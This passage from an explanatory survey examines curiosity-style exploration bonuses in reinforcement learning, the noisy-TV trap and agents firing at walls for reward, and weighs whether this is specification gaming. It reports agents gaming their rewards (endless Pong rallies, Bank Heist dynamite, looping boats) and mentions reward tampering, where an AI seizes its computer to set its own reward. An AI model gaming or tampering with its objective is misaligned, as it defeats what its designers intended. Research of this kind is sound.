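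The noise affected success rates much less than it affected these times. RND's success rate fell by about 11 percent from 90 percent, and the goal-conditioned method's fell by about 8 percent from 98 percent. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so the bonus may not explain the whole difference between their times. The noise was a single random number, which is a milder distraction than a screen of noise, and the agent couldn't produce it by pressing a button.

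### Disagreement among several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, replaced the single forward model with five. Each starts from different random weights and trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience. For a view x and an action a, the bonus is the variance of their predictions:

bonus = ⅕ Σ ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

Here fᵢ is the prediction of model i and f̄ is the average of all five. The formula doesn't include what actually happens next. The predictions differ for places that none of the models has learned, and they converge as data accumulate, even if they are all wrong.

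For the button that sets a feature to 0 or 1 with equal probability, ICM's bonus settles at 0.125 per press. The five models all learn to predict about 0.5, and their predictions differ only because they trained on different samples. If each model averaged its own random sample of the past presses, the bonus for their disagreement would be about 0.002 after 100 presses and 0.00002 after 10,000.

Pathak and colleagues saw the same pattern with handwritten digits, in a task where a 0 always led to another 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. A bonus for prediction error stayed higher after a 1, while the disagreement bonus fell to almost zero after both digits. They also used the Unity maze with a television and a remote control. An agent rewarded for disagreement did about as well as one rewarded for surprise without the television, and better with it. Their agent could start anywhere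 in the maze, which makes the goal easier to find than starting in the farthest room.

Pathak and colleagues also describe a problem similar to the shot at the wall. When a robot arm handles a bunch of keys, it is extremely difficult to predict where each key will go, although the keys don't move at random. The researchers expect the models to settle on an average outcome in such cases, as they do for random ones. If so, five models too weak to predict the light on a wall would all predict the same blurred glow, and the agent would earn almost no reward for firing.

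That requires all five networks to converge on the same blurred prediction. Networks that start from different weights may make different mistakes, in which case firing would keep earning a bonus. The digits and the television don't show whether this would happen, because their outcomes are random rather than difficult to learn.

The extra models also need more memory and computation. In *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble had 26.47 million parameters, ten times as many as a single forward model. An ensemble also does not protect against noise if the bonus still measures error, as it does in the image-based control method from *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (Yamani, Williams and MacDonald, 2026).

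### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, kept a single forward model but gave it a second output. For each pixel j, the model predicts a value ŝⱼ and a variance σ̂ⱼ², which estimates how large the squared error will be. The bonus is

bonus = average over pixels of [(sⱼ − ŝⱼ)² − η σ̂ⱼ²]

where sⱼ is the pixel's true value and η controls how much of the expected error to subtract.

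The model learns both outputs by minimising, for each pixel,

(sⱼ − ŝⱼ)² / (2σ̂ⱼ²) + (λ/2) log σ̂ⱼ²

Predicting a large variance makes the first term smaller but the second larger. With λ at 1, the best variance is the average squared error. For the button that gives 0 or 1, the predicted variance and the average squared error are both 0.25, so the bonus falls to zero when η is 1. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, Mavor-Parker and colleagues set η to 2. At that setting, noise whose variance the model has fully learned reduces the agent's reward.

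The model can't distinguish a difficult effect from a random one. If its predictions of a shot never improve, the variance output learns how large the error usually is, and the subtraction removes the reward for firing. The agent would also lose its reward for anything else the model predicts poorly, including things the model could have learned with more training. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may not remove exactly the error caused by noise. The predicted variance can also be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, where an exploring agent most needs it.

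Mavor-Parker and colleagues let the agent trigger the noise in their tests. In MiniGrid, one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer places with this action available, while the noise-subtracting agent was almost unaffected. In the two video games, an extra action replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Without the photographs, RND and an agent using ICM's features did better than agents rewarded for errors in predicting pixels, but RND and the ICM-feature agent were both vulnerable to the photographs. They conclude that RND can still get trapped when the source of noise has many different images.

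The Atari game Bank Heist also contained a trap that nobody had added on purpose. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and can drop dynamite. An agent rewarded only for surprise in ICM's features kept leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict when the dynamite would explode or where the banks would reappear. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the agent's score rose while it covered less of the maze.

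With the noise subtraction added, the car covered more of the maze and earned a lower score. Dynamite is an ordinary game action whose effect is hard to predict, so this result is the best evidence that the method could also stop an agent from shooting at walls. A test in DeepMind Lab would be stronger evidence, because the banks in this game reappear at random and the explosions weren't the only source of surprise.

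### A television the agent carries

*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to a fire action in a 3D maze. The agent could turn left, turn right, move forward or watch television, and had to find a red box in a randomly laid out maze. Watching television filled its view with fresh white noise. Like the gadget in DeepMind Lab, the television was available everywhere, although its pictures were truly random.

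Over five runs, plain PPO, which has no bonus, reached an average task reward of about 0.85 out of 1. RND and disagreement, two bonuses that are supposed to withstand noise, did not beat it. The only method that beat plain PPO scored about 0.9. It combined RND with a "surprise memory", which gives the agent a bonus for making an unfamiliar kind of error instead of a large one.

The surprise memory uses each error in RND's prediction, not just their total size. One part finds similar errors from earlier in the episode, and a second network uses them to reconstruct the current errors. The bonus is the error in that reconstruction. If the errors after every shot followed the same pattern, the network could learn to reconstruct them, and firing would no longer earn much bonus even if the errors stayed large.

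White noise doesn't have such a pattern, but Le and colleagues suggest that the network can partly copy its input to its output. The agent with the surprise memory watched television less often than the RND agent, but both methods still gave a larger bonus for noise than for ordinary walls or the red box.

Le and colleagues also tested RND in 3D rooms without noise or task reward, and counted how often the agent picked up an object. In a single room with three objects, the RND agent did worse than one acting at random. They attribute this to prediction errors that stay high because the agent sees only part of the room at a time. As with ICM in DeepMind Lab, the novelty bonus made exploration worse even without a noisy television.

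### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal used one network to predict the environment and a "confidence" network to predict how large the error would be. Both trained a little after each observation, and the agent earned the change in the expected error:

bonus = expected error before the update − expected error after it

Noise and familiar corridors both earn nothing, because their expected error no longer changes. If the predictions get worse, the bonus is negative.

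Schmidhuber tested this in a world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others followed fixed rules. The model learned the predictable reactions up to ten times faster with the bonus than with random actions. This shows that the bonus can direct an agent towards what it can learn, but the test didn't include an agent rewarded for surprise. Nearly three decades later, Burda and colleagues still thought that measuring improvement took too much computation to scale easily, which is one reason they developed RND.

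In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Zhibo Hou, Zhiyu An and Wan Du adapted the idea to images and called it Learning Progress Monitoring. Their forward model predicts the next image from the current image and the action. Its error, ε, is the logarithm of the mean squared error over the pixels. The model trains in rounds, each after a fixed number of steps.

A second network, the error model, estimates how large ε would have been before the latest round. To learn this, it trains on a short queue of recent steps, each stored with the error that the forward model made at the time. Writing its estimate for view x and action a as g(x, a), the bonus is

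bonus = g(x, a) − ε

Suppose the mean squared error for one kind of step was 0.10 before the latest round and is now 0.08. The bonus is log 0.10 − log 0.08, or about 0.22. If the error for a screen of noise was 0.25 both before and after the round, watching it earns about zero on average.

The logarithm makes the bonus depend on proportional improvement. A drop from 0.001 to 0.0008 also earns 0.22, so the agent can earn as much from refining a good prediction as from correcting a bad one.

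### Does the bonus measure information?

Hou and colleagues connect their bonus to information gain, the amount by which new data change a learner's beliefs. If p(θ) represents the beliefs about the forward model's weights before seeing data D, and p(θ | D) the beliefs afterwards, the information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

IG = D(p(θ | D) ‖ p(θ))

They prove that

bonus ≥ IG / c

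for some positive constant c. They also prove that the bonus is zero when the information gain is zero, and that the reverse holds if models with different errors always assign different probabilities to the data.

The paper calls the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but it proves only a lower bound, which allows the bonus to be much larger than the gain. If c is 1, for example, an action with a gain of 1 could earn a bonus of 5 while an action with a gain of 2 earned only 2. The agent would then choose the less informative action, even though the theorem holds.

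The proof also assumes independent Gaussian noise that is equally strong everywhere. A maze with one noisy wall doesn't fit this assumption, nor does an action that shows random photographs. Hou and colleagues say the theory is difficult to analyse without the assumption, and they rely on experiments for these cases.

Their argument that the error model is necessary also has a gap. They say that comparing the current forward model directly with a single earlier one could give a negative bonus even when the agent has learned something. The proof requires an earlier model that fits the data better than the current one, but they also say that in practice they use the best-fitting model, or an approximation to it, as the current one. No earlier model can fit better than an exact best fit, so the argument works only when the current model fits less well than the best one.

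### Coverage in MiniWorld

Hou and colleagues tested the bonus without a task reward in the 3D simulator MiniWorld. Their N-shaped maze has three rooms, each with its own textures, and 2,176 states an agent can visit. They ran each method ten times in three conditions and counted the states the agent visited during training. One condition had no noise, one had a wall covered in random pixels, and one replaced the agent's view with a random picture whenever it chose to stay idle.

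| Condition | Best method | States visited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | Temporal distance | 1,276 |
| Noisy wall | Learning progress | 1,434 |
| Idle action shows a random picture | Learning progress | 1,340 |

Hou and colleagues write that learning progress had the highest coverage in every condition, but their graph shows higher coverage in the noiseless maze for temporal distance, the method that Jiang and colleagues developed from episodic curiosity. Learning progress averaged 1,348 states over the three conditions, which implies about 1,269 without noise, only seven fewer than temporal distance.

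The runner-up averaged 1,252 states, so learning progress led by a modest 7.6 percent. Learning progress also covered 165 more states with the noisy wall than without it, although the wall was supposed to be a distraction. Differences between runs might explain this, but if chance can produce a gap of 165 states, it could also have produced the average lead of 95.

The idle action resembles firing, since the agent can use it anywhere and gives up a move each time. The agent rewarded for learning progress kept its coverage in this condition, which is good evidence that random pictures didn't trap it. But the light from a shot follows rules that the forward model can learn, unlike a picture drawn at random.

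Hou and colleagues also compared the methods in Mountain Car, a simple task in which a car moves in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and measured the percentage of cells each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive a random observation instead.

| Bonus | No noise | Noise on demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
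| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Temporal distance | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Surprise minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% |

ICM fell from nearly the best result without noise to the worst with it. Learning progress lost the least, but without noise it covered noticeably less than disagreement or ICM, so there may be a trade-off between robustness to noise and coverage. In the noisy version, it beat disagreement by less than one standard error with five runs each, too little to say which is better. The noise-subtracting method did poorly in both versions, despite its success in the tests by Mavor-Parker and colleagues.

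### What would a shot earn?

With learning progress, the bonus for a shot depends on how quickly the forward model gets better at predicting shots, not on how badly it predicts them. If its squared error halves every ten rounds of training, each shot earns about 0.07. If the error takes 1,000 rounds to halve, each shot earns 0.0007, and almost any other experience the model is still learning from would earn a larger bonus. If the model is too weak to improve, firing earns no bonus, even if the error stays large. ICM would keep rewarding that error as long as the agent had ammunition.

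A learning-progress agent in DeepMind Lab might therefore fire a lot early in training, while the model is learning what a lit wall looks like, and then stop. The model's predictions of shots might get worse during a long period of walking, and the agent could then start firing again to earn a bonus as the model relearns them.

Even an agent that stopped firing might not explore well. Because the mazes in DeepMind Lab keep changing, the forward model's error at each corner eventually stops falling, and the agent then earns no more reward for turning the corner than for watching a television. Disagreement and noise subtraction have the same weakness, because several models would all predict the same average view of the next room, and a variance output would learn to predict a large error at every corner.

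Once the model had learned all it could, the agent would have little reason to cross the maze and might wander roughly at random. In the mazes of Savinov and colleagues, a random agent covered more ground than ICM but far less than episodic curiosity, so learning progress might beat ICM there without coming close to episodic curiosity. The MiniWorld results don't test this, because that maze had a fixed layout.

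None of these experiments used DeepMind Lab's fire action. A direct test would train a learning-progress agent in the generated mazes with and without the fire button, and record how often it fires and its coverage throughout training. If the argument here is right, firing should rise early and then die away, and coverage should end up close to a random agent's whether or not the learning-progress agent can fire.

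## When does seeking novelty serve the task?

A bonus that ignores noise still rewards an agent only for exploring, and designers usually want something more specific. In many video games, seeking novelty happens to be a fairly good way to score points. In others, it doesn't help or even lowers the score. In DeepMind Lab, even a bonus based on an exact measure of exploration lowered the score on two levels.

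### Playing without the score

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on surprise alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two versions of the Unity maze. They used the game scores only to see what the agents had learned.

With features from an inverse model, as in ICM, the curious agent outscored a random one in 36 of 48 Atari games (75 percent). With features from a fixed random network, it did so in 70 percent. If surprise had nothing to do with the score, a result like 36 out of 48 would come up less than once in a thousand tries. But a random agent is easy to beat, and the percentages don't show by how much the curious agents beat it.

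In some games, agents that seek novelty score well without any task reward. Breakout gives points for knocking out bricks, and each missing brick makes the pattern on the screen more complicated, so an agent looking for surprise keeps hitting bricks. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) measured average scores over 100 million frames of Breakout. An ICM agent without task reward averaged 0.070 points a step, compared with 0.007 for a random agent and 0.058 for a PPO agent trained on the score.

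Burda and colleagues suggest that seeking novelty helps agents in games largely because of how people design them. Designers lead players through a game by showing them new things along the way, so an agent that looks for new things tends to follow the intended route. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results and didn't test it. If it is right, there is less reason to expect novelty-seeking to help in a maze that a program generates with the goal in a random place.

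### Hiding the end of the game

A learning algorithm normally receives a signal that an episode has ended and no more reward will follow. Burda and colleagues removed this signal because it can leak information about the task. They point out that an agent earning 1 point for every step it stays alive, and nothing for dying, will get a high score in Breakout. The reward doesn't depend on hitting bricks, but an agent that keeps the ball in play will eventually hit them.

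A bonus for surprise could have the same effect. The bonus is a squared error, so it is never negative, and an agent that expects it to stop at death has a reason to survive however dull the game is. Suppose the bonus is always 0.1 a step and the discount factor is 0.99, so an endless future is worth 10. If the agent gets a signal that death ends the game, it loses all 10 by dying. Without that signal, it treats the start of the next game as an ordinary next step, and if that game also earns 0.1 a step, it loses nothing by dying.

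The curious agents avoided dying. Death sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, losing the last life restores the original wall of bricks.

Seeking novelty helps only where failure returns the agent to something familiar. In My Way Home, success returns it to the familiar, because picking up the vest ends the episode and the next one begins in a known room. An agent trained on surprise alone would have a reason to leave the vest where it is, whether or not it receives an end-of-episode signal.

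### Scores below random

Burda and colleagues report that some curious agents did worse than random ones, for example in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. They suggest that the score may have little to do with what the agent explores, or that the agent may explore badly, but they don't establish which explanation applies to which game.

Pong is easier to interpret. Against the computer, the curious agent's games kept getting longer while its score levelled off, so it had learned to maximise the number of bounces rather than win points, because a winning shot ends the rally. When a curious agent controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

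To look for a more general pattern, Matusch and colleagues took agents that had already trained in three Atari games and Minecraft, and calculated the variety of images each agent had seen. Across 26 combinations of agent and environment, variety correlated with task reward at 0.54 and with similarity to human players at 0.89. They measured similarity by how many of the same images people and agents had seen. The results fit the idea that seeking novelty takes agents to the places games lead people, but they also mean that going to those places isn't enough for a high score.

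An agent can be good at finding novelty and still do poorly at the task. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained only on the RND bonus saw more varied images than any other agent, but it scored about a twentieth as much as an agent trained on the same bonus plus the task reward.

In Minecraft, a first-person 3D world where the task was to collect wood, the apparent close agreement between task reward and the variety of images an agent saw depends on one of the five agents compared. That agent never did anything, so it collected no wood and saw very little. Among the other four, the published figures show no positive correlation. The random agent saw the most varied images, probably because, as Matusch and colleagues suggest, swinging the camera around is enough to produce many different views.

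### An exact count of new ground

The Grid Oracle's bonus depends only on the agent's true position, so camera movement, noise and poor features can't distort it. The table gives the scores that Savinov and colleagues report for every agent on the key-and-door puzzle and the object-collecting level. Task rewards are frequent on both levels, and episodes last one minute, or 900 decisions. In the puzzle, even picking up a key or opening a door earns a reward.

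| Agent | Keys and doors | Good and bad objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no bonus | 22.8 ± 0.5 | 9.41 ± 0.02 |
| PPO with ICM | 20.9 ± 0.6 | 9.39 ± 0.02 |
| Episodic curiosity, offline | 19.9 ± 0.7 | 9.53 ± 0.03 |
| Episodic curiosity, online | 22.9 ± 0.4 | 9.60 ± 0.02 |
| Grid Oracle | 20.9 ± 0.6 | 8.97 ± 0.04 |

The oracle's agent scored 5 percent below plain PPO on the object level, where it sometimes ran around too much and missed good objects. The agent earns the same bonus for a new cell whether or not the cell contains anything useful, so it can gain by leaving an object behind to reach new cells. Savinov and colleagues single out this level as the one where the oracle did worse than the rest, but it fell further below PPO on the key puzzle, by 8 percent.

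These losses are small compared with the gain in the Very Sparse maze, where the same bonus raised the score from 8.6 to 54.3. They are still the clearest evidence that exploration can conflict with the task, because the bonus measured what it was meant to.

The weight of the bonus probably made the conflict worse. Savinov and colleagues chose it on the Sparse maze task and reused it everywhere in DeepMind Lab, reasoning that the levels have similar ranges of task reward. But the oracle agent scored 56.7 on Sparse and about 9 on the object level. At 0.052 points per new cell, an agent can earn as much from around 180 cells as from an entire episode of collecting objects, but would need almost 1,100 to match the score on Sparse. A smaller weight would presumably have reduced the object-level score by less.

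The oracle's agent also trained with an incentive for random actions six times as strong as plain PPO's, which could have caused some of the misses. This is unlikely to be the main reason, since the ICM agent's incentive was nearly four times PPO's and that agent lost almost nothing on the object level.

A novelty bonus isn't always harmful when task rewards are frequent. Both versions of episodic curiosity scored slightly above plain PPO on the object level, and with 30 runs each, the differences are too consistent to be luck.

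Counting can also go wrong when the agent counts observations instead of places. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* applies a count-based bonus to its invented alarm machine, where inspecting the alarm reveals whether it will ever ring but switches off a lively display. Over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection, because the display produces a wider mix of observations. Even when a bonus does lead to useful exploration, that exploration may not help with the task.

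### Rewarding predictability instead

In *SMiRL* (2019), Glen Berseth and colleagues tried the opposite reward and trained agents to avoid surprise. The agent keeps a running estimate of how likely each kind of view is, based on what it has seen so far in the episode. Its reward for reaching a new view s is

reward = log p(s)

where p(s) is the estimated probability. If a square on a game board has been empty 90 percent of the time, finding it empty again contributes log 0.9, or about −0.1, and finding it full contributes log 0.1, or about −2.3. Here "surprise" means that a view is rare in the episode, whereas for ICM it means that the agent predicted the next view badly.

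Berseth and colleagues tested this in two ViZDoom survival scenarios, Take Cover and Defend the Line, in which monsters attack the player. They measured the damage the agents took but didn't use it as a reward. The agents learned to avoid damage, likely because fireballs and hits keep changing the picture, so an agent that avoids them sees a steadier view. Berseth and colleagues report damage as curves over training, without final totals.

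An agent that avoids surprise could also learn to die early, which might be an easier way to keep things familiar if death returned it to a starting view it already knew well. The same kind of restart gave the curious Atari agents a reason to stay alive, because they sought new views.

*Information is Power* (2021) applies a related reward, for reducing uncertainty, to another ViZDoom scenario, Defend the Center. An agent controls this environment by finding and shooting the monsters. Firing is useful there, and it makes the world easier to predict because dead monsters no longer move around. The DeepMind Lab mazes had nothing to shoot, and firing only added flashes of light to the walls.

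### Danger that arrives and goals that don't

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two rewards directly in small two-dimensional worlds. In a fixed maze, the agent that avoided surprise stood still, while the one that sought surprise found the goal consistently, which even an agent trained on the task reward did not do. In a second world, where the task was to catch butterflies that flew at random, the agent that avoided surprise learned to catch them because a caught butterfly stops moving. The agent that sought surprise learned to leave them alone.

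Rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise also worked in Tetris, where new blocks keep falling and an agent that does nothing soon loses. This was a better training signal than a reward for surviving.

These results suggest that whether seeking novelty helps depends roughly on whether problems arise without the agent doing anything. They do in Tetris and Take Cover, where the agent needs to keep its surroundings under control and novelty is often a sign that it is failing. In a quiet maze, nothing happens until the agent moves, so an agent that avoids surprise has no reason to look for the goal.

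Hugessen and colleagues built an agent that chooses between the two rewards. After each episode, it calculates

feedback = |H − H_random| / H_random

where H is the entropy, or variety, of what it saw in the episode, and H_random is the figure for an agent acting at random. It then favours whichever reward has made the larger difference. This led it to seek surprise in the maze and avoid it in Tetris and in a large field of butterflies, where it caught more than half of them.

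In a small, crowded field, the agent made the wrong choice. A random agent catches most of the butterflies there, so catching them makes little difference to the variety, and the agent learned to avoid them. Hugessen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agent earned high task rewards in all the worlds they designed. The formula measures which way the agent can push the variety, not which way would help with the task. In simplified versions of Seaquest and Space Invaders, neither direction helped much, because agents trained on the score saw about as much variety as random ones.

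Some tasks require an agent to both seek novelty and avoid surprise. Berseth and colleagues also built a haunted house for the agent to escape, where they had to add a novelty bonus to the reward for avoiding surprise. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) has two policies take turns controlling one agent, one looking for surprising situations and the other trying to get back to predictable ones. The paper tests this method in Atari games and ViZDoom, but Hugessen and colleagues warn that this kind of contest can make training unstable.

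*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) describes a similar trade-off with empowerment, a reward for influence over what happens next. Agents rewarded for novelty sometimes went back and forth between a few states, while those rewarded for empowerment avoided risky randomness but sometimes stayed in a "comfort zone" and explored too little. For an agent with a simple, fixed representation of its world, mixing empowerment with a reward for information gain gave a better balance between exploration and safety.

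### When to expect agreement

How often the task reward arrives is only a rough guide to whether seeking novelty helps. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) kept a task fixed and varied what the agent was rewarded for. The agent had to cross a grid along an invisible path that stayed the same throughout the episode. Any step off the path sent it back, so it had to find the path by trial and error and remember it. The novelty bonus rewarded views that differed from earlier ones in the episode. The table gives success rates for an agent with one type of memory network, averaged over ten runs.

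| Task reward | No bonus | With bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only for finishing | 16% | 56% |
| Also for each step of progress along the path | 75% | 61% |
| Also for re-entering known squares | 7% | 55% |
| For finishing, minus a small charge for each step off the path | 0% | 55% |

The second and third rewards are equally frequent, but the novelty bonus hurt agents rewarded for progress and greatly helped agents rewarded for re-entering known squares. The progress reward already teaches the agent the path, so the bonus mostly interferes. The re-entry reward teaches nothing useful, so the agent still needs a reason to explore. With the small penalty, agents without the bonus stopped taking risks and stayed on squares they knew to be safe.

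The harm in the second row also depends on which bonus is used. A different bonus rewards only the first visit to a place, and only if that place is less familiar than the last. With this bonus, this agent's success rate stayed about the same, at 78 percent, while the success rate of an agent with another memory network rose from 67 to 82 percent.

Exploring also helps only if the agent can use what it finds. An agent without memory succeeded 6 percent of the time when rewarded only for finishing, and almost never when it also received the first bonus. The bonus rewarded it for visiting more squares, but it couldn't remember which ones were safe.

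A novelty bonus doesn't always help, even when the task reward is rare. Burda and colleagues added a surprise bonus to the task reward in five Atari games with sparse rewards, and report better scores in four. In an appendix, they say the difference wasn't large. The average in Venture rose from 0 to 416, with a standard error of 416. With three runs, that means one run scored and the other two got nothing. In Private Eye, the average fell from 5,020 to 3,037.

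A novelty bonus is therefore most likely to serve the task when the agent must pass through unfamiliar places to succeed and the task reward doesn't already guide it there. Failure should lead back to familiar places, and the agent should have no easier source of novelty than making progress. The DeepMind Lab mazes meet the first two conditions, since an agent that covers enough ground will eventually find the goal. But they fail the last one when the agent uses ICM, because firing the gadget or staying near a patterned wall takes less effort than crossing the maze.

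Seeking novelty can also stop serving the task partway through an episode. Once an agent has found a goal it can return to, and a good route there, every detour for novelty delays its return.

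## Is firing at walls specification gaming, and can a bonus be added without inviting it?

Firing at walls fits DeepMind's definition of specification gaming, although the researchers who first saw it used other names. One objection is that the bonus was only a training aid, and that the environment's reward described the goal correctly but the agent failed to find it. Which description is right depends largely on the weight of the bonus, because above a certain weight even a perfect learner would fire at walls. Researchers can rewrite a bonus so that the best policy stays the same at any weight, but the agent still has to find that policy.

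### Two descriptions of the same behaviour

The argument for calling this specification gaming is that the designer added a bonus to make the agent explore, and the agent collected it by firing at a wall. Krakovna and colleagues, who count such extra rewards as part of the specification, give a similar example from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The intended goal was to finish the race quickly, but the agent earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over.

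The argument against calling this specification gaming is that the reward in DeepMind Lab's goal tasks matched what the designers wanted. The environment gave 10 points for reaching the goal and nothing for anything else. Plain PPO also often missed the goal in those mazes, and nobody would call that gaming. On this view, ICM is part of the learning algorithm, like PPO's entropy term, and an agent that fires at walls has a bad search method.

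That defence doesn't work for the runs without a task reward. In those runs, the bonus was the whole reward and was meant to make the agent cover ground, but the trained agent covered less than a random one.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provides a test that helps locate the disagreement. Each of its small test worlds has a reward that the agent can see and a performance function that it can't. A world poses a specification problem if the two differ, and a robustness problem if they agree but the agent still does badly. In the DeepMind Lab mazes, performance would be the number of goals reached, which matches the environment's points but not the sum of points and bonus that PPO maximised. By this test, firing at walls is therefore a specification problem if the bonus counts as part of the reward, and a robustness problem if it doesn't.

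Krakovna and colleagues write that, for someone developing learning algorithms, specification gaming is a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to achieve the objective it was given. Even by that standard, firing at walls doesn't look good, because researchers judge exploration methods by the task reward, and the bonus is only a means of earning it.

### Who calls it what

Savinov and Lillicrap called the behaviour procrastination and didn't mention specification gaming. In the paper, Savinov and colleagues described "couch-potato" issues, in which the agent gets instant gratification by exploiting actions whose consequences are hard to predict. Theorists refer more directly to reward hacking. *BAMDP Shaping* describes a "reward-hacking policy", and Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, present their method as a way to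 prevent agents from hacking intrinsic rewards. Their first example of the danger is the television in the Unity maze.

DeepMind's essay on specification gaming doesn't discuss curious agents. Neither does Krakovna's public list of cases, *Specification Gaming Examples*, at least in a copy from April 2024. None of its roughly 60 entries describes a noisy television or an agent firing at walls for surprise.

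Two entries come close to the ICM agent's case, because their agents also exploited a model's errors. In one, an agent trained inside a learned model of a Doom scenario found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting fireballs. The other describes planners that choose routes through whatever parts of the world their model represents worst. In both entries, the designers wanted an accurate model and its errors made bad plans look good, whereas ICM rewards the agent for the errors themselves.

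The omission is only weak evidence that experts reject the label, because the list relies on contributions and perhaps nobody submitted this case. Krakovna also meant the list for clear hacks, not merely suboptimal behaviour, and a contributor could reasonably have been unsure whether this case qualified.

### Tampering and misgeneralisation

Reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the physical form of its objective, is a different failure that can look similar from the outside. Krakovna and colleagues give an extreme example in which an AI system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. The ICM agent fired a gadget that the game provided, and the code computed the bonus as written, so it did not tamper with its reward.

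ICM does blur the distinction a little. Designers commonly assume that an agent's actions can't affect the specification, but ICM's forward model trains on whatever the agent observes, so the agent's behaviour changes the size of later bonuses. In principle, an agent could deliberately keep the model inaccurate by avoiding experiences that would improve its predictions. Nothing suggests that the firing agents did this. Every shot gave the model more training data for predicting shots, which if anything reduced the bonus.

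The other failure is goal misgeneralisation, which *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes as a more subtle mechanism than specification gaming. The agent's abilities carry over to new situations, but the goal it has learned does not. For example, an agent trained in mazes where the goal always stood beside a red wall might walk competently to the nearest red wall when the goal is elsewhere, even though its training reward was correct. The firing agents, by contrast, learned to do what their reward encouraged, since shots earned a bonus during training.

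### The weight at which firing becomes the best policy

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can reach a goal worth 10 every 100 steps, for ever. Those goals are worth

10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 5.8

In the earlier example, firing forever for a bonus of 0.5 a step was worth 50. If that bonus is multiplied by a weight w, firing is worth 50w, which is more than walking to the goal is worth when w is above about 0.115. These numbers are invented, and they leave out any bonus the agent earns on its way to the goal. If walking earned 0.05w a step, the threshold would rise only to about 0.13.

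Limited ammunition doesn't change the weights at which firing increases the agent's total reward. As before, each shot only delays the other rewards by one step, which here reduces their value by 0.058.

Distance matters far more.

| Steps between goals | Value of the goals | Firing wins above a weight of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 15.3 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 0.115 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 0.031 |
| 400 | 0.18 | 0.004 |

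Designers add a bonus because the task reward is rare, but the rarer the reward, the smaller the bonus weight at which the best policy starts firing at walls. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 increases this threshold from 0.115 to 0.19 when there is a goal every 100 steps.

Savinov and colleagues used weights of 0.55 in DeepMind Lab and 0.01 in ViZDoom, which fall on opposite sides of most of these thresholds. This is suggestive at best, because nobody published how much a shot earned.

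The threshold also determines whether firing is a fault of the reward or a failure of the agent's search. If the weight is above the threshold, firing is the best policy, and a better learning algorithm would fire more reliably. If the weight is below it, the best policy is to walk to the goal, and an agent that fires has failed to find that policy. To an agent that has never reached a goal, firing looks worthwhile at any positive weight. Firing could therefore begin as a failure of search and, with a large weight, remain the best policy after the agent has found the goal.

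A fading bonus can have a threshold too. Forbes and colleagues consider an agent that earns α/n on its nth visit to a tile within an episode and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. After n visits to its present tile, wasting t steps there is better than moving on if

1 − γᵗ < the sum of αγᵏ / (n + k + 1) for k from 0 to t − 1

The left side is the reward lost by delaying the goal, and the right side is the bonus collected in the meantime. With α at 0.025 and γ at 0.995, one wasted step loses 0.005, while a second visit to the tile earns 0.0125. The agent gains by turning on the spot three times, after which the bonus for another visit no longer exceeds the loss from delay. The formula assumes the goal is immediately within reach. When the goal is farther away, discounting shrinks the loss from delay, so the agent gains more by collecting bonuses first.

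### Extra rewards that cancel out

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of extra reward that leaves the best policy alone at any weight. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For moving from s to the next state s′, the agent earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Take three rooms, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 3 and 5, and a discount factor of 0.99. Walking from A to B earns 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97. From B to C the agent earns 0.99 × 5 − 3 = 1.95, and returning to A costs it 5. Discounted to the start, the loop is worth

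2.97 + 0.99 × 1.95 − 0.99² × 5 = 0

The agent gains nothing by going round again. The same cancellation happens on any path, because each step adds the potential of the state it enters and the next step subtracts it. In a task that never ends, with potentials that stay bounded, only −Φ of the starting state remains. The agent can't change where it started, so the extra reward adds the same amount to every policy and doesn't change their ranking.

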